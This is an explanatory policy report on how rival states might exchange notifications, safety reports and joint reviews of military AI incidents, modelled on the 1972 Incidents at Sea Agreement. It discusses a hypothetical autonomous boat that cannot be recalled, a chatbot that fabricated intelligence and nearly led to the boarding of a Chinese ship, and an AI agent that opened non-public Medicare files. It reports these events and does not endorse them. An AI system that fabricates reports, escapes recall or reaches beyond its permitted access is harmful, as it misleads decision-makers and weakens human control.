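# Exchanging Military AI Incident and Near-Miss Reports Between Rival States

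## What would rival states exchange, and for what purpose?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, steer uncrewed boats and aircraft, sort intelligence and watch for signs of attack. These systems sometimes fail near another state's forces, and that state then has to work out whether it has seen a mistake or the start of a fight. In an exchange of incident reports, rival states would tell each other about such failures as they happen or afterwards. The idea is based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep encounters between their navies safe, and on the practice in aviation and nuclear power of reporting mistakes so that others do not repeat them. Such exchanges between military rivals remain mostly a proposal, although the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026.

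### One fault, two events

A hypothetical case illustrates what states could report. State A keeps an autonomous patrol boat in waters that State B also claims. One morning, in low sun and choppy seas, the boat's recognition software mistakes one of B's weather buoys for a small attack craft approaching fast. The boat fires and sinks the buoy, but nobody is hurt. A week earlier, on A's test range, a second boat with the same software had made the same mistake about a floating marker in the same light, and an engineer had cut power to the gun before it fired. Her team had listed the fault to be fixed in the next software update, which the patrol boat had not yet received when it sank the buoy.

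The sinking of the buoy is an *incident*, an event in which a military AI system malfunctions or acts outside its orders and causes harm, damage or a confrontation. The episode on the test range is a *near-miss*, the same kind of failure but stopped by someone or by luck before it did harm. The sinking is also an *unintended engagement*, the use of force against a target that the commander did not mean to attack. In the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems (DoD, 2023), the term covers both persons and objects, so a buoy counts. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

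Neither event is yet a *loss of control*, in which operators cannot direct, correct or stop a system that is still acting. The sinking would become one if A's operators ordered the boat home after the first burst but the boat, out of radio contact, went on to the next buoy. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described this problem in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Militaries want autonomy partly so that a vehicle can carry on when its communications fail, but its operators cannot recall it until they regain contact.

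These terms are less clearly defined than the boat example suggests. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab, left open which behaviours of an AI model should count as incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, counts an event as an incident only if it endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. One sunken buoy might not meet that standard, and the test fault certainly would not.

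Causes can also be awkward to report. DoD counts any inability of a system to perform as intended as a "failure", and the causes it lists include coding errors, human mistakes, and enemy jamming, spoofing and decoys. B's own electronic warfare could therefore have caused the shooting of B's buoy, and A might be unable to tell in the first hours.

### Notification, safety report, review

A state could send its rival an *incident notification*, an urgent message during or just after an event, to prevent a mistaken response. It could also send a *safety report*, a later account of what failed and why, so that others can avoid the same failure. Or the two states could hold a *joint review*, a regular meeting to go through past incidents.

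| | Incident notification | Safety report | Joint review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the other side from answering a mistake as if it were an attack | Let others avoid the same failure | Clear up disputes about past events and repair the procedures |
| Speed | Minutes to hours | Weeks or months, after an investigation | Fixed dates, for instance once a year |
| Content | What happened, where, whether the system is still acting, what its owner is doing about it | The failure mode, its cause and the remedy | Both sides' accounts of the same events |
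| Recipient | Duty officers and the leaders who decide on a response | Engineers, testers and safety staff | Delegations of officers and officials |

The firing calls for a notification. B's commander will soon know that one of A's boats has sunk a buoy, and A's message has to reach him before he decides whether to send a warship, shoot at the boat or wait. The message can say just that the boat fired without orders, that A has disabled its gun and is bringing it home, and that no other attack is under way. A can explain the cause later, since it probably does not know it yet and a wrong first guess would make B doubt the next message.

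Some existing hotlines are too slow for exchanges this urgent. Elmgren and Koh point out that the Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They also see a shortage of expertise. Whoever answers has to understand what an AI malfunction is before judging what a particular one means.

For the test fault, a safety report would be more useful to B than an urgent call. B saw nothing that it could misread, and a call about a gun that did not fire would more likely alarm B's duty officer than calm him. The report would describe the *failure mode*, meaning the specific way a system goes wrong under specific conditions. Here, a small floating object with a mast, low sun and short waves together lead the software to classify the object as a fast attack craft. If B runs boats with similar software, it can try those conditions on its own range.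 Sharing the report also serves A's interests, because the objects that B's boats are most likely to shoot at by mistake in those waters belong to A.

Sharing reports for that reason carries a risk. In CNAS's 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre warned that shared test standards could help a rival field more effective weapons, and that a state would have to decide whether it fears an adversary's reliable AI more than its unreliable AI. The warning applies at least as strongly to safety reports. It barely applies to a notification that a boat fired by mistake, because that information doesn't help the rival build a better boat.

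The firing should also get a safety report once A's investigators have finished. A joint review would then address questions the two documents leave open, such as why the notification took three hours or whether B accepts A's account of where the boat was.

Other authors make similar distinctions. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with routine information sharing, incident notification and post-incident review as separate functions. For civilian AI, the slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, treat information sharing as continuous, many-sided and meant for collective learning, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government authority.

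Rival states have no authority above them to receive such a notice. Elmgren and Koh, who borrow the civilian distinction, say "notification" instead of "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a regulator and their channel would be voluntary. Civilian schemes may also not cover the armed forces at all. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its criteria on ten incidents. It discards one of them, the reported Israeli use of AI to identify targets, because military applications are outside its scope.

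### What the rival can see

B will learn of the sunken buoy even if A says nothing, because it has radar tracks, wreckage and a weather feed that has stopped. B would find out about the test fault only if A or a spy disclosed it.

This difference affects how much A reveals by sending a message and how well B can check it. A reveals little by notifying B of the firing, because B already knows the main fact and lacks only the explanation. B can also compare the message with its own evidence. For example, a recording of three bursts would disprove a claim that the boat fired once. When A reports the test fault, it tells B something B did not know, and B cannot tell whether A has kept quiet about four other faults.

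A state can watch an incident happen and still miss important facts about it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a follow-up to the 2021 paper, sorts the features of uncrewed systems by whether a rival could check them from outside. A rival can follow a vessel's position and movement, read its markings, receive its broadcasts and sometimes see its weapons. It cannot readily verify whether the vessel is autonomous or remotely controlled, or what it is instructed to do if attacked. In some cases it cannot even establish which state operates the vessel. So B can see the shots but not whether a person or a program chose the target, which is what it most needs to know.

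The other state will not see every incident, and it may see some near-misses. If A's boat had sunk one of A's own buoys off A's coast, that would have been an incident B knew nothing about. If the boat had swung its gun towards one of B's patrol ships before an operator stopped it, B's crew would have seen the near-miss, and their response could have turned it into an incident within seconds. A near-miss like that needs a notification as urgently as the firing does.

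### Confidence-building, and why AI events are easy to misread

Diplomats would class all of this as *confidence-building measures* (CBMs), which are arrangements between states, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began adopting them after the Cuban Missile Crisis, starting with a leaders' hotline in June 1963, and the Helsinki conference of 1975 formalized the concept. Horowitz and Scharre follow the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in dividing CBMs into four groups: information-sharing and communication; inspections and observers; "rules of the road" for military operations; and limits on readiness and operations. Notifications, safety reports and reviews all belong to the first group.

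CBMs are appealing partly because they require little of states. They are often voluntary, and Shoker and colleagues note that states can start small and can change or drop them more easily than treaties. Romansky (2025) turns to them in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* because global talks on military AI are deadlocked.

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) work only where both sides want to avoid a clash. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of a US drone over the Black Sea, then struck it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), a CNAS report, says this conduct would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The report also says that probably no CBM would have prevented the collision, because CBMs cannot stop a state that wants to break the rules.

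AI needs measures of its own partly because its software is brittle. A machine-learning system can do well in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change, often in a way that no human crew would. It is hard to imagine a sailor mistaking a buoy for an attacker at 50 metres, so if an AI system does, B may look for a motive. Software can also follow its programming exactly and still do something that no commander would have wanted in that situation.

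Intent is also harder to read. Horowitz and Scharre asked whether the other side should take an autonomous system's shots as a signal from political leaders or as an accident. They conceded that human-commanded forces raise the same question, but said that a human crew can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while the AI systems of 2021 could not. Language models have since weakened that contrast, but B still cannot see what orders the boat had or how its software interpreted them.

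Speed is another danger, because minor errors could compound before people have time to step in, particularly if autonomous systems on both sides react to each other. CNAS's 2024 report notes that missile warfare at sea in the western Pacific favours whichever fleet strikes effectively first, so a commander who thinks an attack has begun has strong reason not to wait for an explanation. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's 2023 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, also describes how AI systems that lack robustness could malfunction and lead to miscalculation and escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports the policy expert Meserole's view that it would be exceedingly difficult to calm a crisis once a state had mistaken an AI accident for aggression.

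These are expert judgements about events that have mostly not happened. CNAS itself observes that few major wars have begun by accident. It also distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows an unplanned event, from inadvertent escalation, in which a planned act provokes a stronger reaction than the acting state expected. A notification can help with the first, but if B is angry that A sent an armed robot into the disputed waters at all, an apology for the buoy will not settle the matter.

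### The autonomous incidents proposal

The proposal that most later work cites came out of this worry. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) had argued that states find it hard to know how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of warfare until they have fought with it, and that dialogue modelled on Cold War CBMs could speed up the learning. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, had also called for US–Chinese CBMs that would extend to military AI, and he too used the 1972 agreement as his example.

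In their January 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre named the idea an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They proposed it for further study and did not press states to adopt it. It would mainly set rules for how autonomous vehicles should behave when they meet another state's forces, especially in the air and at sea. They modeled it on the 1972 agreement and on maritime prize law, which for centuries governed which vessels warships and privateers could attack, and how they should treat the crews, when they were far from any superior. They argued that rules of conduct suit autonomous systems because other states can observe a vehicle's behavior but not its code. An ideal rule would also be self-enforcing, because breaking it would hurt the state that did so.

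The proposal also includes sharing information about deployments in disputed areas and military consultation on questions that arise, possibly with a hotline for incidents in real time. A's firing on the buoy fits this design well because it breaks a rule in public view and the hotline can carry the notification. The test fault has no obvious place in the design, which provides for telling a rival where the boats will be but not what went wrong with them on the range.

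Later writers have extended the idea of an Autonomous Incidents Agreement towards reporting. Shoker and colleagues cite it under incident sharing, alongside near-miss reporting in aviation and healthcare. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, an essay excerpted by Russia Matters, presents it as an agreement states could turn to after an accident, with protocols for transparency.

Detailed work on such an agreement came slowly. Founders Pledge, the charity behind *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether one was feasible. One participant in the resulting workshop guessed that more person-hours of thought went into confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before it. CNAS's 2024 report raises the question of how states might share results from "accidents or near-accidents". Its summary of recommendations covers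 signals, exclusion zones, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed systems and ways to indicate a loss of control, but includes no procedure for sharing lessons from accidents or near-accidents.

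## What has gone wrong with military AI so far, and who was told?

The proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement focused on armed boats and aircraft, but the AI error that seems to have brought the United States and China closest to a clash came from a chatbot that an intelligence analyst was using.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

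Their account rests entirely on unnamed sources. According to *US military AI blunder*, a detailed retelling in Hindustan Times, four people described the move to intercept the ship, and two people, who may or may not be among those four, described the armed party preparing to board. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes both details to the four. Several sources are better evidence than one, but they may have heard the story from each other, and no document has been made public.

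An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapon components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Ynet points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. The officers planning the boarding learned that AI had helped produce the report only when someone looked at it again, shortly before the operation.

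The second step probably did as much damage as the first. A trained analyst, at least, will have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but much less about the same answer laid out as an official report. The people who had to decide about the ship didn't know a chatbot was involved, so they couldn't treat the report with more caution for that reason.

One source called the report "entirely false", but nobody has said publicly how the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented an item, misread a real one, or mistaken an ordinary industrial part for something worse, and each of these errors would need a different remedy. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation,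 and which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding party.

Washington has not confirmed the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* found no official statement from either. The Pentagon had also not replied to Engadget when it published Campbell's (2026) *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. In China, the state-run Global Times reported the episode two days after CNN, quoting two Chinese analysts but no official. None of these accounts mentions any American message to Beijing before the story broke. Unless the US told Beijing privately, China learned from the American press, months later, that US troops had been about to board one of its ships because of a software error.

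This was a near-miss as this report uses the term, though an unusual one, because the AI controlled no weapon or vehicle and people made every decision after the chatbot answered. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship on their commanders' orders, which is about as clear a sign of intent as a state can give. The United States would then have had to explain that the order was real but the reason for it was false. It could have done so quickly only if somebody had known within hours that a chatbot was involved, and the people in charge did not know until the last moment. A state can notify another of an AI incident only if it can trace where AI entered the decision.

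Shen Yi of Fudan University, one of the analysts in the Global Times, argued that cooperation on such cases need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. He wanted mechanisms to stop a technical failure from growing into a security crisis. That is a call for notification and doesn't cover safety reports. The view is his own, though state media chose to publish it.

### The school in Minab

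The ship incident was a near-miss, but on 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. A letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), puts the reported total at 175 or more.

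Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the building from the compound, and in 2018 they showed a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the change and entered it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the database the military uses to draw up its targets. Analysts looked at the site again in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

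The AI in this case was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many military and intelligence sources and helps staff work through possible targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, relaying a Bloomberg report, explains that staff could now prepare targets in minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence. It did not, and nobody from the teams that assess risk to civilians had reviewed the site.

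This may not have been an AI failure at all. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News agrees that nothing shows Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. If so, the software worked as intended on bad data, and the mistake was to rely on it for a check it was not built to make. But the senators' July letter cites press reports from that month that the system did carry warnings about dated intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". The software needs such warnings if it lacked them, but if it had them, the staff needed time to heed them.

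Minab also does not clearly fit the definition of an unintended engagement. The missiles seem to have struck a site on the target list, but the description of the site was wrong. Most people would call that unintended, since nobody has suggested that a commander meant to hit a school. A state unwilling to report it could still argue that the weapon, the software and the operators all did what they were supposed to.

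Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. Iran knew without an American message that missiles had hit it, and analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a weapon Iran does not have. The Trump administration nevertheless first pointed to Iranian forces. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered a full investigation in March, and the senators cite reports that he had the result in April. By late September the Pentagon had neither published the result nor publicly accepted responsibility, and its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the matter was still under investigation. A UN fact-finding mission had by then found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

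An urgent notification would have served little purpose here, because the two states were already at war and Iran was unlikely to mistake an accident for the start of one. A safety report would be more useful, since any army that feeds old target lists into fast software could repeat the error. After the strike, Palantir built new functions for Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that should disqualify a target. A person quoted by Bloomberg said these functions have already found some anomalies. A one-page report could describe the failure and its remedy. The details now public came from leaks.

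### Patriot missiles and drone boats

The best-documented cases are older and involve automation that predates modern AI. The Patriot air-defence system that US forces used in the 2003 Iraq war classified aircraft and missiles by fixed rules about speed, height and flight path, rather than by patterns learned from data. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members.

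A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, traced the shooting to several causes. The software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery lacked its full communications equipment and could not easily ask anyone else what they saw. Its crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react fast and trust the system.

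Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had also mistaken for an incoming missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It said even a rare fault was dangerous because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The board also noted that problems identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in many training exercises, and it could not understand why nobody had fixed them.

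Britain got a full account of what had happened to its aircraft, but it was an ally fighting in the same campaign and could hold its own inquiry. A rival might not get such an account. Everyone concerned already knew about the first shooting when an American battery killed an American pilot ten days later. A safety report from a foreign navy is unlikely to be more effective than that warning unless somebody has the job of acting on it.

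India's accidental launch of a BrahMos missile in 2022 and the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War likewise owed nothing to modern AI.

The US Navy's drone boats are closer to the systems that the CNAS proposals describe. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a test off California the month before, one boat stalled and another drove into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Officials had been trying to fix a software fault on the stalled boat at the time. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Some weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went overboard. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment.

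One person familiar with the events told Reuters that both resulted from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Such problems are common in systems built from several firms' parts, and this one would interest any navy that builds its boats the same way. The collision became public because Reuters obtained videos and spoke to a dozen people. No other state's ships were involved, so the United States had no one to notify. But the Navy wants such boats largely with China in mind, and Chinese officials could learn about the collision from the article.

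Ukraine has produced no public inquiry as detailed as the one into the Tornado, though it ought to supply more cases than anywhere else. Both armies there fly drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. When one hits the wrong thing, outsiders can hardly tell from the wreckage whether a software error or jamming caused the miss, and neither army has much reason to explain. But in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer described the danger exposed at Minab as familiar in semi-autonomous warfare.

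### A civilian delay

War and secrecy explain part of the silence, but reports can be slow even without them. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, even though Australia and the United States are allies and no weapon or military secret was involved.

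Such a delay can include the time before anyone notices, the time it takes to work out what the agent did, and the time spent deciding whom to tell. A safety report would still be useful after twelve weeks, but an incident notification would not.

### What armed forces write down

A state can share only the incidents it has recorded. The US military has an elaborate system for recording accidents, organised around harm. The Pentagon's instruction broadly defines a mishap as an unplanned event that injures people, makes them ill or damages property. The services sort mishaps into classes by the severity of the injuries and the cost of the damage. Class A, the highest, includes deaths and losses in the millions of dollars. The system excludes damage and injuries from enemy action.

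Accident reporting works tolerably well for the drone boats, because a collision damages property and so leads to a report, an investigation and a database entry. But the entry doesn't have to show that AI was involved. An investigator can correctly file the event as a collision between two small craft, and an officer who later searches for AI failures will miss it.

The ship near-miss does not meet the definition, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. The services also collect reports of hazards and near-misses, but they do so to prevent injuries and damage in flying, sailing or handling weapons. An analyst who has put a false sentence into a document is unlikely to think of the safety office. The natural remedy in intelligence work is to withdraw or correct the report. A withdrawal need not record which model produced the error, what the analyst typed, or what other material the model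 was given, and no engineer could reproduce the failure without that information. If the chatbot was commercial, some of that information may be held by a company and not by the government.

Minab falls under yet another system, the one for assessing civilian harm, which has shrunk. Crow and Warren, two members of Congress, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about an evaluation that the Pentagon's inspector general completed in May 2026. They wrote that staff who handled civilian harm had left their positions across the department. Those staff would normally establish what went wrong in a strike.

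So three failures involving software would go to three separate offices, each with its own questions and none focused on AI. The Pentagon does not publish an AI incident log that would bring them together. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays the reason officials and analysts gave CNN, which is that the military and the intelligence agencies are adopting AI piecemeal, with different tools under different rules and no single set of guidelines for how people should use them. Lessons are not shared automatically even within one large programme. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* mentions that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon devise a mechanism for sharing lessons learned from its joint command-and-control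 effort. That effort links sensors and commanders across the services and relies on AI to make sense of the data. The Pentagon still has to work out how its own branches will learn from each other, so it is some way from writing safety reports for China.

After the CNN report, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to let inspectors general examine the ship and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their view that no intelligence product that might prompt action against "a nuclear-armed adversary" should contain AI-generated errors. They also objected that the administration had revoked National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 rules for AI in national security. Their letter relies on existing press reports, and Gulf News notes that it does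 not independently establish the failures, which an inspector general with full access could do.

### The cases nobody hears about

The senators also want the inspectors to see any other cases that may not yet be public, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). There is some reason to expect that such cases exist. The Indian Express reports that one of CNN's sources said similar AI fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since the tools came into common use, but this claim comes from a single unnamed person, who gave no number.

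The scale of use also suggests that there have been more cases than the one reported in the newspapers. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its in-house platform for generative AI, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If, purely for illustration, one prompt in a million led to a serious false statement in a document that somebody acted on, there would have been tens of such cases in those five months. The true rate could be far lower, because most prompts surely concern routine office work, or far higher among analysts working under time pressure. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell, and without a log the Pentagon may not be able to tell either. The Defense Science Board made the same argument about Patriot, where the number of chances to fail mattered more than the low odds of failure on each.

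The public cases cannot fill that gap, because how each became known had little to do with how common that kind of failure is. The Tornado and school cases became public because they left dead people and identifiable wreckage, and the ship and drone boat cases because insiders talked to reporters. Failures that killed nobody, happened in secret work and were never leaked are missing, and they are probably the majority. They are also the near-misses from which the people running a safety-reporting system would hope to learn most.

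Public reports can also describe incidents that never happened. In 2023, after a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, a story spread that an AI-controlled Air Force drone had attacked its own operator in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* found no evidence for it. The Air Force called the story a hypothetical thought experiment, and Hamilton withdrew the claim. Minab is a milder example, since headlines about an AI strike claimed more than investigators had found about the software. A count of press reports would therefore miss most real failures and include a few false ones.

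The sample is also skewed by country. Almost every case here is American, mostly because the United States has reporters with sources in the Pentagon, senators who write letters, and allies who hold inquiries. China and Russia also put AI into their forces, but neither has published a comparable account of a failure, which does not mean their systems fail less often. For now, the Chinese military can study American failures in the press, while the Pentagon has to rely on spies to learn about Chinese ones.

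## How did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement work, and why did it last?

Rival states learned of the AI failures of 2026 from the press or from the wreckage. The US and Soviet navies, whose rivalry was more dangerous, had a direct channel from 1972 and met in most years to review incidents between their ships and aircraft. Most proposals for exchanging AI incident reports draw on this precedent, so it matters what kind of information the two navies shared.

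### Two fleets in the same waters

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov led a build-up of the Soviet navy, which grew in the mid-1960s from a coastal force into one that sailed to the same trouble spots as the American fleet. The naval historian David Winkler, cited in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, attributes the decade's collisions and unsafe flypasts to this build-up.

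Some of the encounters were accidents, but many were harassment. Crews aimed guns at passing ships, and pilots flew low over decks. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind while its aircraft land, so a destroyer can stop the landing by crossing its bow. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber made a low pass near the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea and crashed into the water, killing its crew. Officers had to judge within moments whether they were watching bad seamanship, a provocation or the start of an attack.

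The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. On 25 May 1972, during Nixon and Brezhnev's Moscow summit, Gorshkov signed the agreement with John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy.

### What the two navies promised

The agreement has ten short articles. Article I limits it to warships, naval auxiliaries and military aircraft. Under its definitions, a warship must have a crew under naval discipline and an aircraft must be manned. These requirements mattered little in 1972, but they matter now that militaries operate uncrewed ships and aircraft.

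Article II commits each side to the international collision regulations, the "rules of the road" that merchant captains also follow. Those rules did not fully cover one ship spying on another, and Article III fills that gap. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations. A ship that shadows another must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance", as quoted in a Federation of American Scientists summary. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges. Both navies could keep spying on each other, which probably made the rules much easier to accept.

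Article IV requires pilots to approach with caution and bans mock attacks, aerobatics over ships, and dropping objects near them. Under Article V, ships signal before they launch or land aircraft, and aircraft show lights at night where feasible.

Under Article VI, a navy planning something dangerous to shipping or aircraft, such as a missile test, must as a rule warn others three to five days ahead. It broadcasts the warning on the ordinary radio services for mariners (European Leadership Network, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, 2016). The article also provides for more use of the International Code of Signals, in which flags, lights or spoken letters stand for fixed messages. In 1974 the two navies adopted an extra table of signals so that a captain could announce a manoeuvre to a crew whose language he did not speak.

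Only Article VII resembles incident reporting. Under it, each navy gives the other's naval attaché, the officer who represents his navy at the embassy, "appropriate information" about collisions and other incidents between their ships and aircraft. The agreement does not define "appropriate". Article VIII renews the agreement every three years unless one side gives six months' notice, and Article IX provides for a yearly review.

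Article X set up a committee to consider fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The navies never adopted any, so whether a captain came too close remained a matter of judgement. The agreement also applies to submarines only when they are on the surface. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. Submarines depend on staying hidden, and a navy could hardly complain about an underwater collision without revealing where its boat had been.

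At the first yearly review, in May 1973, the two sides added a protocol that banned mock attacks on each other's civilian ships. Merchant and fishing crews took on no new duties. Their governments only had to tell them about the rules.

### The *Harlan County*, 1980

*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the procedure worked in one case of harassment without a collision. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

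The yearly review was due in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, thought about postponing it, and Pentagon civilians had already considered delaying it or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement. He also argued that harassment was a reason to go, since the review was where the navy could seek redress for violations. His view prevailed, and two weeks later the American delegation raised the *Harlan County* incident in Moscow. Winkler doesn't record how the Soviets answered.

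The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), a fleet instruction that the navy has since replaced, describes how a captain builds such a case. He promptly sends a message with positions, courses, speeds, ranges and the signals exchanged, so that the navy's leadership can talk to the Russian attaché soon after the event. He must not delay the message to collect evidence. Within 15 working days he follows it with a written report containing a chronology, charts and, if possible, video. According to the instruction, clear video is by far the most convincing evidence, and it should include part of the captain's own ship in the foreground to give perspective. Close-ups taken for intelligence purposes have limited value because they do not show the overall situation.

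A rival's complaint can also start an investigation inside one's own navy. When Russia accuses an American ship of a violation, its crew has to explain what happened, and fleet headquarters evaluates the case.

The attaché's message came after the encounter, and the review could come months later, so neither could stop a captain who was about to open fire. For that, the ships relied on flags, lights and radio calls to each other. In the terms used for AI incidents, the navies had a form of urgent notification between ships and a joint review between headquarters, but nothing that amounted to a safety report.

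### Admirals instead of diplomats

Under the US Navy's instruction, messages to the attaché "are not diplomatic protests", and officers should not call them that. Governments make protests through their diplomats. This separation made the exchanges easier, because a foreign ministry that receives a protest has to defend its country's honour, often in public. An admiral who hears that his pilots fly too close can tell them to keep further away without conceding anything.

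John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, described that kind of adjustment at a news conference in 1983, three weeks after the yearly review. He said that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had complained about how American fighters closed in on Soviet bombers near US exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures. Neither side had to explain why its crews had acted as they did.

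The United States and Russia argued publicly over an encounter in the Philippine Sea on 7 June 2019. The US Navy accused the Russian destroyer *Admiral Vinogradov* of coming within 50 to 100 feet of the cruiser *Chancellorsville*, and it released pictures. The Russian military blamed the American ship, as NPR's *U.S. Navy* (2019) reported. Once both governments had published their versions, neither could easily back down. But the navies could still discuss the encounter when their delegations met in Washington on 18 July. According to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), the consultations address the past year's encounters between ships and interceptions between aircraft.

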